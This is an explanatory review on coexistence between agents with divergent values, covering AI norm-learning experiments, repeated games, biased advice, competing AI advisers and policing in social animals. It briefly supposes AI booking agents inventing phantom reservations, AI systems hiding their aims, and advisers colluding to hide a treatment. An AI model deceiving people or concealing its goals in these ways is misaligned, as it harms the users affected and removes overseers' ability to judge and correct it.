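In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could work out a group's hidden rules. The newcomer, a small model from Google's Gemma family, had to answer difficult exam questions and could do better by seeing the reasoning of two other models. Those two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". The experiment used 48 such rules. When the newcomer could learn only from a record of its last ten debates, it rarely followed the rule and got fewer than 30% of its answers right. A newcomer running on one of Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet models also mostly failed to follow the rules.

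Adding a component that only found the rule and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably, though performance varied a lot between kinds of rule. When the other models also had meaningless habits, such as inserting a particular symbol, the newcomer copied those too, even when Wynn and colleagues penalised it for this. They note that children also imitate pointless actions, but less when imitation has drawbacks.

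This was a hard test, because the rules were deliberately arbitrary and a refusal gave no hint of what had gone wrong. A model that does badly with "brimble" may do well with more familiar norms. The experiment also measured only the ability to work out a norm when following it is rewarded. An AI that understood a community's norms perfectly would know which offences go unpunished, so to be safe it would also need a reason not to commit them.

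### Cooperation instead of alignment

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) go further in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* and argue that the aim should be cooperation rather than alignment. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings so that their own users are sure of a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise in response to demand that doesn't exist. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, though every system has done what its designers specified.

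Something similar has already happened with pricing algorithms, which have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. Situations like these usually have several equilibria, some much better than others. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society steers towards the good ones. This process may include competition between the society's members.

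One objection to having a clever enough AI predict how everyone would respond and choose the best plan is that people change their behaviour once they know that somebody is predicting it. Even a correct decision may fail if the people affected had no way to contest it, because those who consider an arrangement illegitimate resist it or withdraw.

They also consider the objection that many interacting AI systems could collude or race to the bottom, whereas a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee. But that single system would still have to operate among people, firms and other algorithms that react to it, and if its values were subtly wrong, nothing else could correct it. They don't expect competition alone to produce cooperation, because cooperation usually requires repeated dealings with partners you can identify, and AI agents may be anonymous or retrained between deals.

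The restaurant story shows that it isn't enough for an agent to serve its own user faithfully. It is weaker evidence against alignment in the sense used here, which concerns everyone a system affects, because a booking agent that cared about other diners wouldn't invent bookings. Good intentions can also go wrong, as when considerate drivers all leave a crowded main road and jam the side street. Such cases show that institutions are a useful addition to shared values, but leave open whether they could replace them.

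### A truce or a shared principle

Some political philosophers doubt that a peace resting only on interests can last. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) calls such a peace a modus vivendi and compares it to a treaty between rival states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not serve its interests, but both are ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once either side became dominant.

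Rawls hoped for a sturdier overlapping consensus, in which people with opposed views of life support the same principles of justice for different moral reasons. One citizen might defend toleration because of a religious faith, and another because of Kant's or Mill's liberal philosophy. A third might have no wider doctrine and simply think that political values such as liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The test is whether each would still support the principles if their own side came to dominate.

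The consensus Rawls described is still far less than full agreement. He thought that only oppressive state power could keep a whole society committed to one religion or philosophy. Nor did he require everyone to join the consensus. In his view, a lasting democracy needs the willing support of a substantial majority of its politically active citizens, and it can tolerate people with sixteenth-century attitudes as long as they remain a small minority. Rawls was less sure about utilitarians, because restricting some people's liberties might maximise total welfare. The same worry applies to an AI that follows rules only as a means of maximising some total.

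The philosopher John Gray argued in 2000 that Rawls's consensus still left too little room for conflicting values, and that political theory should aim for a modus vivendi instead. Gray's modus vivendi is more than a truce, because it can draw on custom, culture and personal values as well as interests. Rawls's consensus does not rest on self-interest alone either, so the two ideas are closer than they sound.

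Self-interest may nevertheless sustain coexistence better than Rawls expected. Political scientists such as Adam Przeworski and Barry Weingast have modelled democracies whose citizens care only about their own advantage. In these models, a party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects to do better in the long run under democracy than by fighting. Citizens defend rights they don't personally need because they expect others to defend theirs, and this discourages those in power from breaking the rules. Unlike a treaty between states, this arrangement is designed for power to change hands.

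This is a good answer to Rawls for ordinary shifts in power, but it works only while no party can overturn the order alone. Hanson's peace with robots would therefore need either robots that respect property on principle or enough other parties able and willing to punish robots that don't.

### What shared values would add

Even if law could keep the peace, shared values might give people a much better life. Wei Dai told Hanson that solving the problem of values would give us everything, while peace alone would leave us with a small share of the world's resources. Grace similarly argued that agents who each want only their own pleasure can do no better than trade, but that you would gain more from an AI that wanted your pleasure. Grace compared the gains from trading with the world economy to the gains if its "most heartfelt wish" were to please you. Hanson saw the dispute as one of emphasis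 and put the chance of solving values so completely at almost zero.

Grace still expected law to get more attention than values, and thought it should, because compliance with a rule is easier to check. Finding out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks is hard, but finding out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values is virtually impossible. Checking values is harder still with an agent smarter than you, because you can't follow its plans, and everybody except the developers would have to take its good values on trust. Grace made an exception for an AI so powerful from the start that only its programmer has any say in what happens, since values probably matter most in that case.

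Values also matter when somebody has to enforce the law. Hadfield and colleagues emphasise that a law has no effect if the police won't arrest, judges won't rule and voters won't remove leaders who ignore the courts. They don't think enforcement requires public spirit. People might punish offenders because others would punish them for failing to, or to show that the rules are still in force. But they say that what motivates people to take on the burden of punishing others is a challenging open question.

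Motivating an AI agent may be harder, since a fine deters only an agent that wants to keep its money. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* questions whether penalties imposed from outside will transfer easily to machines, and suggests building machines to count a community's condemnation of an action as a reason against it. That amounts to giving them a value, although a much narrower one than caring about everything people care about. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes to avoid even this by using explicit mechanisms that people can verify to constrain agents' behaviour, whatever goes on inside them. Such a system would depend less on the AI agents' values, but the people running it would still have to prefer enforcing the rules to taking bribes or ignoring violations.

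## How much divergence formal models allow

When no court will enforce a deal, parties who expect to meet again can often enforce it themselves, because each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. Game theorists have worked out when that threat is strong enough to deter cheating. With one addition, their calculation also shows how much ill will there can be between the parties before the deal fails.

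### Repeated dealings

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both players get 3 points if they keep a deal and 1 if they cheat each other, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly and, as before, each counts the other's points as worth a fraction *a* of their own. This weight is 0 if a player is indifferent to the other's points and negative if the player enjoys the other's losses. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses the same formula but excludes negative weights.

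Suppose both players keep the deal until somebody cheats, and then cheat in every later round, a plan known as grim trigger. A round of mutual honesty is worth 3 + 3a to each player. Cheating an honest partner is worth 5, so the cheater gains 5 − (3 + 3a) = 2 − 3a in that round. Each later round is worth only 1 + a, so the cheater loses 2 + 2a in every one of them.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. Losing a point in every later round is as bad as losing δ + δ² + δ³ + … points now, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating when

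2 − 3a ≤ (2 + 2a) × δ/(1 − δ)

and rearranging this gives

δ ≥ (2 − 3a)/(4 − a)

for any weight above −1 and up to 1/4.

| Weight on the other's points | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later round | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| 0 (indifference) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| −0.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| −1 (pure opposition) | 5 | 0 | impossible |

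Indifferent players can cooperate if they value the next round at least half as much as this one. If they discount the next round only because they might not meet again, their dealings need to last at least two rounds on average. At a weight of −0.5 they need to last 4.5 rounds, and at −0.9 about 25. If the players' weights differ, each has to meet the condition for their own weight, so their dealings need to last long enough for the more hostile player.

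That is a lot of tolerance, since a player with a weight of −0.5 would give up a point to make the other lose anything over 2 points, which is more hostile than most people are to their business partners. At −1, the threat no longer works. Mutual honesty is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 to each player and mutual cheating is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so neither loses anything if the deal breaks down. Agents who are indifferent to each other can move towards this position if each wants all of a fixed resource, but fighting over it usually destroys some of it, which gives them a reason to share.

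Goodwill above 1/4 causes a different problem. A player who cares that much does better by staying honest even against a cheat, so the threat to cheat back isn't credible. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, noted that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements for this reason. The players can instead use a punishment in which the cheat has to stay honest while the victim cheats. For weights between 1/4 and 2/3, both are willing to carry this out, and the minimum discount factor keeps falling, to 0.2 at a weight of 0.5. Above 2/3, honesty is the better choice even in a single round.

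These cutoffs depend on the payoffs and on how quickly extra points lose value. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the logarithms of payoffs, so each extra point matters less than the one before. With payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 1, this lowers the weight needed for honesty in a single round from 1 to about 0.47.

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If you expect your partner to cheat in every round, you do best by cheating too, unless your weight is above 1/4. Expectations can matter as much in a single round. Suppose a lone cheat gets only 4 points but the victim loses 2. Two players with weights of 0.5 will each keep the deal if they think the other is at least 50% likely to keep it, and will otherwise cheat, even though their values are the same in both cases. Hashidate shows that this can also happen when players don't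 know how altruistic the other is, and concludes that cooperation depends less on altruism than on what players believe about each other.

### Mistakes, endings and gossip

Grim trigger fails part of the definition of stable coexistence, because it never recovers from a shock. If the post loses a parcel and the buyer takes this for cheating, cooperation ends for good. A more forgiving plan is to punish for a few rounds and then resume cooperating. Indifferent players need only two rounds of punishment if their discount factor is at least 0.62. At a weight of −0.5, cheating gains a player 3.5 and each round of punishment takes away only 1, so the punishment has to last at least four rounds, and four are enough only if the discount factor is at least about 0.95. At −0.9, it has to last at least 24 rounds. Hostile partners can therefore keep a deal, but they need longer punishments, so each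 misunderstanding interrupts their cooperation for longer.

The threat also depends on nobody knowing when the dealings will end. If selfish players know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, because no rounds follow. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that few economies have a known end date. However, an AI system may have one if it is due for replacement on a particular day.

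A threat can also disappear if nobody has to carry it out. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) models a game in which each separate state in a player's plan, such as "cooperating" or "punishing", slightly reduces that player's payoff. If nobody cheats, a player can do better by dropping the punishing state, and grim trigger fails. The players can prevent this by opening with a short spell of mutual punishment, so that each needs the punishing state to reach cooperation. With the payoffs used here, the paper's formula implies that this works as long as each state reduces a player's payoff by no more than a third of a point per round.

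Cooperation can last even when partners change, as long as agents learn how others have behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested AI agents that gossip about each other. In the underlying model, one agent can give up some points so that another gains more. If everybody sees every refusal, and a single refusal ends all help, selfish agents will help as long as their discount factor is at least the points given up divided by the points gained. When the helper gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 4, the minimum is 0.25.

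### Gains from different tastes

The weight a measures only how much each party cares about the other. Parties can also differ over which goods they want, and this difference often makes it easier to get along. Suppose there is one unit of each of two goods. One party values them at 0.8 and 0.2, and the other at 0.2 and 0.8. If each takes half of both goods, each gets a value of 0.5. If they trade until each has all of its favourite, each gets 0.8. If both parties valued the goods at 0.8 and 0.2, no trade could benefit both, because anything one gained the other would lose.

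The parties still have to trust each other to complete the trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two people who would both be better off if they swapped caps, and notes that any market has to overcome or avoid the dilemma this creates. In the example with two goods, each party starts with half of both and agrees to hand over the half it values less. A party that takes the other's half but keeps its own ends up with 0.9, and the other party ends up with 0.4.

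If fresh goods arrive every round and both parties use grim trigger, they need a discount factor of only 0.25, half of what indifferent players needed before. If each party values its favourite at v and the other good at 1 − v, the minimum discount factor is (1 − v)/v, which is 0.67 at v = 0.6. At v = 0.5 the parties have identical tastes and nothing to trade, so no discount factor below 1 is enough. Parties whose tastes differ more therefore need less patience to cooperate, the opposite of what one would expect from the distance between their values alone.

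This works because each party cares only about its own share. If one person wants a book banned everywhere and another wants to read it, their difference causes conflict again.

### Advice from someone with different aims

People who want to cooperate often depend on each other for information, but different aims give them a reason to mislead. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a biased adviser can credibly tell a decision maker when nobody can check the adviser's claims and making them doesn't directly affect either party's payoff.

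Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on flood defences, and the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million. An engineer knows the right amount but always wants to spend 10 million more. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the spending and their own ideal. The minister knows the engineer's bias, b, which is 0.1 of the range.

The engineer can't credibly give an exact figure. If the minister believed such figures, the engineer would report 40 million when the truth was 30. But the engineer can credibly say something vaguer, such as "low" when the right amount is below 30 million and "high" when it is above. The minister responds with the middle of the range, spending 15 million after "low" and 65 million after "high". When the right amount is 25 million, the engineer wants 35 million. Saying "high" would lead to spending 30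 million more than that, while "low" leads to spending only 20 million less, so the engineer truthfully says "low". The cutoff is 30 million because the two messages are equally good for the engineer at that amount.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the general rule. With two messages, the cutoff is 1/2 − 2b, which is above zero only if b is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the minister should not believe anything the engineer says. With more messages, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it to cancel the temptation to exaggerate. If the lowest range has length x, the lengths of N ranges add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

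The table shows how much the best possible advice reduces the minister's average squared error, compared with deciding alone.

| Bias as a share of the range | Distinguishable messages | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |

A slightly biased adviser is nearly as useful as an unbiased one. The advice loses value gradually as the bias grows, and it is almost worthless by the time the bias reaches the firm threshold at 1/4. The table also assumes that the two settle on the most informative equilibrium, which is better for both of them. But another equilibrium always exists in which the minister ignores the engineer, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

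The figure of 1/4 is specific to this set-up. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) analyses small biases without assuming that all states are equally likely or that losses are squared. People are also averse to lying even when it carries no penalty, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this aversion to the theory.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that a little random error in transmission can also make the parties better off at almost every level of bias. They describe an earlier example by Roger Myerson in which a sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is, but otherwise can't tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent. The sender is willing to reveal this much, but would reveal nothing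 through a reliable messenger.

### Competition between misaligned advisers

Several biased advisers may be almost as useful as one who shares your aims. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can consult several AI advisers before acting. The advisers know things that the user doesn't, and each has its own preferences about what the user does. The theory requires that some weighted mix of the advisers' utilities, plus a constant, match the user's utility to within a small error, ε, for every action and state of the world. No single adviser needs to have values close to the user's.

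One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three drugs and three systems. Each system values the patient's health as the doctor does, but adds 0.3 to its score if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. An equal mix of the three systems gives every drug a bonus of 0.1. This favours none of them, so the mix matches the doctor's utility exactly.

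The biases cancel because they point in different directions. If the best treatment is sometimes no drug, all three systems share a bias against that option, since no sponsor profits from it. The equal mix then overrates every drug by 0.1 compared with no treatment, and even the best choice of constant leaves an error of 0.05.

When the condition holds, the user does well in every equilibrium among the advisers. A user who tries them all and then consults only the most useful one does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. The same limit applies to a user who keeps consulting all of them, if an aligned adviser could have told the user the best action. Collina and colleagues also consider a user who reports their beliefs honestly and is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always do so. This user still comes close to the best possible result, with extra losses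 from imperfect choices and from whatever the conversation fails to convey. That guarantee also requires the user's information and the advisers' to be substitutes, meaning that knowing one makes the other less useful.

This proof by contradiction covers a user who picks one adviser. Suppose the user were doing worse than the limit allows. Any adviser could then win the user over by acting as an aligned adviser would. In an equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one an aligned adviser would bring about. Any weighted mix of their utilities must then be at least as high for the present outcome. But one such mix nearly matches the user's own utility, so the user can't be doing worse than the limit allows.

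The example of a trial shows why two advisers have to be aware of each other. A judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether the accused is guilty. The chance of guilt is two-thirds. The prosecutor gets 2 points for the conviction of a guilty person, 1 for the conviction of an innocent one, and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 points for the acquittal of an innocent person, 1 for the acquittal of a guilty one, and nothing for a conviction. The judge's score is the sum of theirs, so a correct verdict is worth 2 and a wrong one is worth 1. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, whether or not the accused is guilty.

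If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent client and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A client reported as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and this judge acquits at even odds. Half of the guilty therefore go free, and the judge averages 5/3 points instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew this would reveal the truth, because convicting all of the guilty would raise the prosecutor's average from 2/3 to 4/3. When the lawyers take each other into account, the judge gets the full 2 points in every equilibrium.

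The judge can learn from the defence lawyer only because the model has advisers commit in advance to how they will report. The engineer in the previous example could not make that commitment. Collina and colleagues think commitment suits current AI systems, which companies release with fixed weights, but accept that it may suit future agents less well if they change over time.

They also tested whether a mix of AI advisers can match a user better than any single adviser. In one test, the user was a language model that rated 1,000 moral scenarios by common sense, and the advisers came from 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. The reduction was 71% to 75% when the target was the average human rating of films. A plain average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser on films, so the weights matter, although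 the user never needs to know them. Mixes of up to nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any one model did. These errors are averages, so they could be low even if the mix were badly wrong about the one option the advisers steer the user towards.

Collina and colleagues simulated small games with up to six advisers and computed their equilibria, using invented preferences and one set drawn from film ratings. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second adviser significantly improved the user's outcome.

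Adding advisers helps most when their errors are independent. If each adviser's utility is the user's plus independent random error, a large enough group will almost certainly meet the condition. With ten actions and ten states of the world, the paper's formula requires about 1,660 advisers to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, though fewer may be enough. Real systems tend to share biases, like the secular lean that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found in all 21 of its models, and no weighting can remove a lean that every adviser has. The equilibrium also assumes that advisers change course one at a time, so it doesn't protect against drug companies agreeing to hide a cheaper treatment.

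### What the models leave out

In all of these models, the weaker party keeps something that the stronger one cannot take. In each round of the repeated game, a cheat can deprive an honest partner of at most 3 points, and the partner can always retaliate in the next round. The minister and the judge make the final decision, whatever their advisers want. A party that could take what it wanted by force, or expected to be able to soon, would have different incentives.

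The models also treat values as fixed and, for the most part, known. The minister can allow for the engineer's bias only because the minister knows its size and direction. An AI system that hid its aims would deprive people of that knowledge. Proving that an equilibrium exists also does not establish whether agents who learn or evolve would reach it.

The thresholds are also in different units: a weight on another agent's welfare, a share of the range of possible decisions, and an error in a mix of utilities. No formula converts them into one another, or into the distances between survey answers that Zhang and colleagues measured, so knowing that a model lies 0.6 from the human mean doesn't tell you whether it falls inside any of these limits. To find out, you would have to measure how much it would give up to help or harm someone, or how far its preferred decision differs from yours on a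 particular question.

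## Social animals: how groups hold together when members want different things

Biologists can't ask animals about their values, so they infer what an animal wants from what it does, such as which way it walks, whether it lays eggs, and which rivals it gives way to. These preferences over movement, breeding and rank take the place of values in animal studies.

Inferring preferences from behaviour can easily become circular. A baboon that follows its troop north may have wanted to go north, or it may have wanted to go south but not alone. If researchers treat the orderly march as proof that the baboons agreed, and then explain the order by that agreement, they learn nothing about how much disagreement a troop can tolerate. The useful studies measure divergence separately from its outcome, for instance by the angle between two animals' first steps before others respond. Even this measurement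 can't distinguish a difference in preference from a difference in belief, such as two animals remembering the food in different places.

Genes offer a measure that doesn't depend on behaviour at all. Relatedness, r, is how much two animals share genetically beyond what any two members of the population share. It is 0 for strangers and 0.5 for full siblings in most species. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), rely on Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. It predicts that natural selection favours helping another animal when

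r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. An animal should give up one offspring for a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than two. Relatedness therefore works much like the weight *a* in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that ancestry sets it. No wasp knows its r, so this is a measure of shared genetic interest, and it leaves open what the wasp feels about its sisters.

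### Which way to go

A group that stays together can go only one way at a time. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated groups in which most members had no preferred direction. Each animal turned away from neighbours that came too close, and otherwise moved towards its neighbours and lined up with them. A few also had a preferred direction, which they balanced against following their neighbours. No animal could tell which others had a preference, or whether its own side was in the majority.

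Couzin and colleagues gave two small subgroups different preferred directions. With five animals on each side in a group of 100, the whole group took the average direction when the two preferences were close and picked one at random when they were far apart. When the directions differed enough, adding a sixth animal to one side made the group go that way.

Averaging becomes less worthwhile as the angle between the animals' preferred directions grows. If two animals want to go in directions 60 degrees apart, a path down the middle gives each 87% of the progress it would have made alone. At 120 degrees each makes half the progress, and at 180 degrees neither makes any.

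The strength of the preferences mattered as well as the angle. When about a tenth of a simulated group knew where to go, giving their preference more weight made the group's course more accurate but also made the group more likely to break up. So two groups with equally divergent preferences can have different chances of staying together, depending on how strongly their members weight those preferences.

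Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues tested the model on wild olive baboons in 2015. They put GPS collars on 26 members of one troop, about 80% of its adults and subadults, though on some days as few as 16 collars recorded data. The team looked for moments when one baboon walked away from another. They called it a "pull" if the second baboon followed and an "anchor" if the first gave up and came back.

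When two baboons tried to lead a third in different directions, the third took the average if the directions were close and chose one if they were far apart. It was also less likely to follow at all when the others disagreed. *Compromise or choose* (Papageorgiou, Nyaguthii and Farine, 2024) places the switch from averaging to choosing where the directions were between 72 and 96 degrees apart, so the critical angle is a range. Couzin's paper doesn't give a single critical angle either. When the baboons chose a side, they had an 80% chance of joining the larger party if it had at least three more baboons than the other.

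Papageorgiou and colleagues repeated the analysis on vulturine guineafowl, large ground-dwelling birds that live alongside the baboons in Kenya. They tracked nearly all the adults in two groups and collected more than 500,000 cases of one bird leading or trying to lead another. In the first group, the change happened between 78 and 130 degrees. In the second, where they had much less data, they found only one threshold, at 117 degrees. The guineafowl followed the majority 80% of the time once it led by eight or nine birds in one group and four or five in the other, a bigger lead than the baboons needed.

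Most of these disagreements were probably trivial, though it is impressive that a simple model predicted the same pattern in a monkey and a bird. Papageorgiou and colleagues point out that their method picks up many moment-by-moment decisions, such as which way to go round a tree. The baboon team also admitted in a later paper, *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure*, that its first study had neglected the habitat. Two baboons that set off together may both have been avoiding a thicket rather than agreeing with each other.

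Members who don't care where the group goes can help it agree. *Collective Decision-Making*, the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's overview of research by Couzin and others, lists a 2011 paper that found that uninformed individuals promote democratic consensus. In that work, which included experiments with schooling fish, animals without a preference tended to follow the larger faction, which stopped a stubborn minority from deciding where the group went.

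### When staying together costs too much

The biologists Larissa Conradt and Tim Roper call what an animal loses by going along with the group, instead of doing what suits it best, a consensus cost. When these costs outweigh the benefits of company, an animal does better by leaving, and the group is likely to split.

Suppose five antelope graze together and would like to stop after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours. Each animal loses one point for every hour between its preferred stopping time and the group's, and gains 5 points from the safety of the group. If the antelope that wants 10 hours decides for everyone, the others lose 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, so all four leave. If the group stops at the middle preference, 3 hours, the five lose 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7 points, and only the antelope that wants 10 hours leaves.

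The antelope want the same things in both cases, so how much divergence a group can tolerate depends partly on who makes the decisions. Conradt and Roper concluded that a group usually loses less when its members share decisions than when one leader decides, mainly because shared decisions are less extreme. In the example, the total loss is 11 points when the group follows the middle preference and 30 when it follows the hungriest animal. If a random member decided each day, the average total would be 16.

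Schaposnik, Hsu and Dunbar, in *Modeling social cohesion with coupled oscillators*, treat each animal's daily schedule as a cycle that its companions can pull into step with their own. Groups in their model can break up once schedules diverge beyond critical thresholds, though stronger social ties make this less likely. Homing pigeons flying in pairs behave similarly. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues, earlier GPS tracking showed that two birds averaged their routes when the routes were close together, but when the gap passed a threshold, either one bird led or the pair separated.

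In some species, groups split routinely. Busia, Schaffner and Aureli, who studied spider monkeys, write that a group can divide temporarily when its members disagree about what to do or which way to go. The subgroups meet again later, so the wider group recovers from the disagreement, as stable coexistence requires.

Permanent splits are also common among primates. *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons* attributes many of them to competition between females over food, and others to competition between males over mates. In species with large, family-based groups, females first groom increasingly within cliques. The cliques then range over different areas and finally separate, often along maternal lines. Coexistence has then failed by the definition used here, but this may do little harm if there is enough room and food for two groups.

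### Policing in bees and wasps

Most worker bees and wasps have no such exit, and their conflict is over who reproduces, which matters more than a route. Workers are female, and in many species they have functioning ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Each would gain by laying eggs while the others did the work. She would then be a free rider, a group member who benefits from cooperation without contributing.

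The temptation depends on how closely the workers are related. A male bee has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Workers with the same father therefore share everything they inherited from him, and on average half of what they inherited from their mother. This makes their relatedness 0.75. If the queen has mated with n males who each father an equal number of workers, the average is

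r = 0.25 + 0.5/n

which is 0.5 for two fathers and 0.3 for ten, about the number with which a honeybee queen mates. A colony with one father is above the two-thirds weight that made honesty the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but a honeybee colony falls far short of it.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers explain how many workers should lay eggs if nobody stops them. Suppose e workers lay and w don't. A worker that starts laying replaces some of her nephews with her own sons, and her gain is proportional to (1 − r)/e, because the more workers lay, the less each additional one achieves. But the colony loses her labour and raises fewer sisters and nephews, at a cost proportional to 2r/w. The numbers settle where the gain equals the cost, and in a large colony this gives

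share of workers laying eggs = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

or 14% with one father, 33% with two and 54% with ten. In a real honeybee colony with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs.

Policing, in which group members stop or punish others' selfish behaviour, explains the difference. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers. Those eggs are almost certain to die, so a worker gains very little by laying them, and natural selection favours workers that don't try.

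Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this idea by comparing nine wasp species and the honeybee, the only ten species for which they had all the data. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's, so at 98% a worker's egg is only 2% as likely to survive. They counted a worker as reproductive if dissection showed active ovaries. The table shows five of the ten species.

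| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, with queen | Reproductive workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

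Across all ten species, the correlation between policing and the share of reproductive workers was −0.94. Squaring this suggests that policing can account for about 88% of the variation between species, on the logarithmic scale Wenseleers and Ratnieks used. In colonies with a queen, a larger share of workers tended to reproduce in species whose workers were more closely related (a correlation of +0.82), the opposite of what we would expect if relatedness made workers less selfish.

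Relatedness does matter once policing stops. Colonies that have lost their queen don't police, and they rear a last batch of males before dying out. In these colonies, more closely related workers laid less, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The correlation was −0.79, so relatedness accounts for about 62% of the variation in laying. Wenseleers and Ratnieks also think high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve.

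Low relatedness among workers gives them a reason to police each other. In a honeybee colony with ten fathers, a worker has a relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons but only 0.15 to the average fellow worker's sons, so she gains if she eats a fellow worker's egg and leaves the queen's. With one father, her relatedness to fellow workers' sons rises to 0.375, so she no longer has that reason. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite an analysis of more than 100 species that found this pattern, although it left much of the variation unexplained. Hornet workers, for instance, police each other even though their queens usually mate once.

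So the insects with the most divergent genetic interests can have the most orderly colonies. This is the clearest evidence from animals that enforcement can make up for a lack of shared interests, but it comes from only ten species, nine of them in one family. Policing and relatedness are also correlated (at −0.60), which makes their effects hard to separate. Comparing colonies of the same species with and without a queen removes differences between species, but a queenless colony is doomed, so its workers also have less future work to neglect. The Norwegian wasp doesn't fit the pattern well, since about 8% of its workers were reproductive with or without a queen, even though policing was 94% effective.

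Workers also decide which larvae become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if honeybee larvae could choose, about half would become queens, but only about one in 10,000 does. Workers rear most larvae in small cells and feed them too little to become queens. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so workers can't control their development this way. Up to 20% of the females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers quickly kill the surplus.

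These methods keep a colony productive, but a human society that starved most of its daughters into a life of labour would be dominating them. The bees would meet the requirement, in the definition of stable coexistence used here, that a group recover from shocks, but not the requirement that it subjugate no one.

Coercion also leads to evasion. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some females in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens. These miniature queens make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, who would otherwise have policed them.

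### Policing in monkeys

Bees spread policing among thousands of workers. In one group of pigtailed macaques, monkeys from south-east Asia, three males did most of it. They broke up fights without physically taking sides. They intervened in only a small share of fights, so it wasn't obvious how much difference they made.

In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) studied how a group of monkeys behaved without its policing males. The group had 84 members, including four adult males, and lived in an outdoor compound at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia. On about ten days over twenty weeks in 1998, the team separated the three policing males from the others for ten hours. An observer recorded which of the remaining monkeys groomed each other, played together, sat in contact or stayed within arm's reach.

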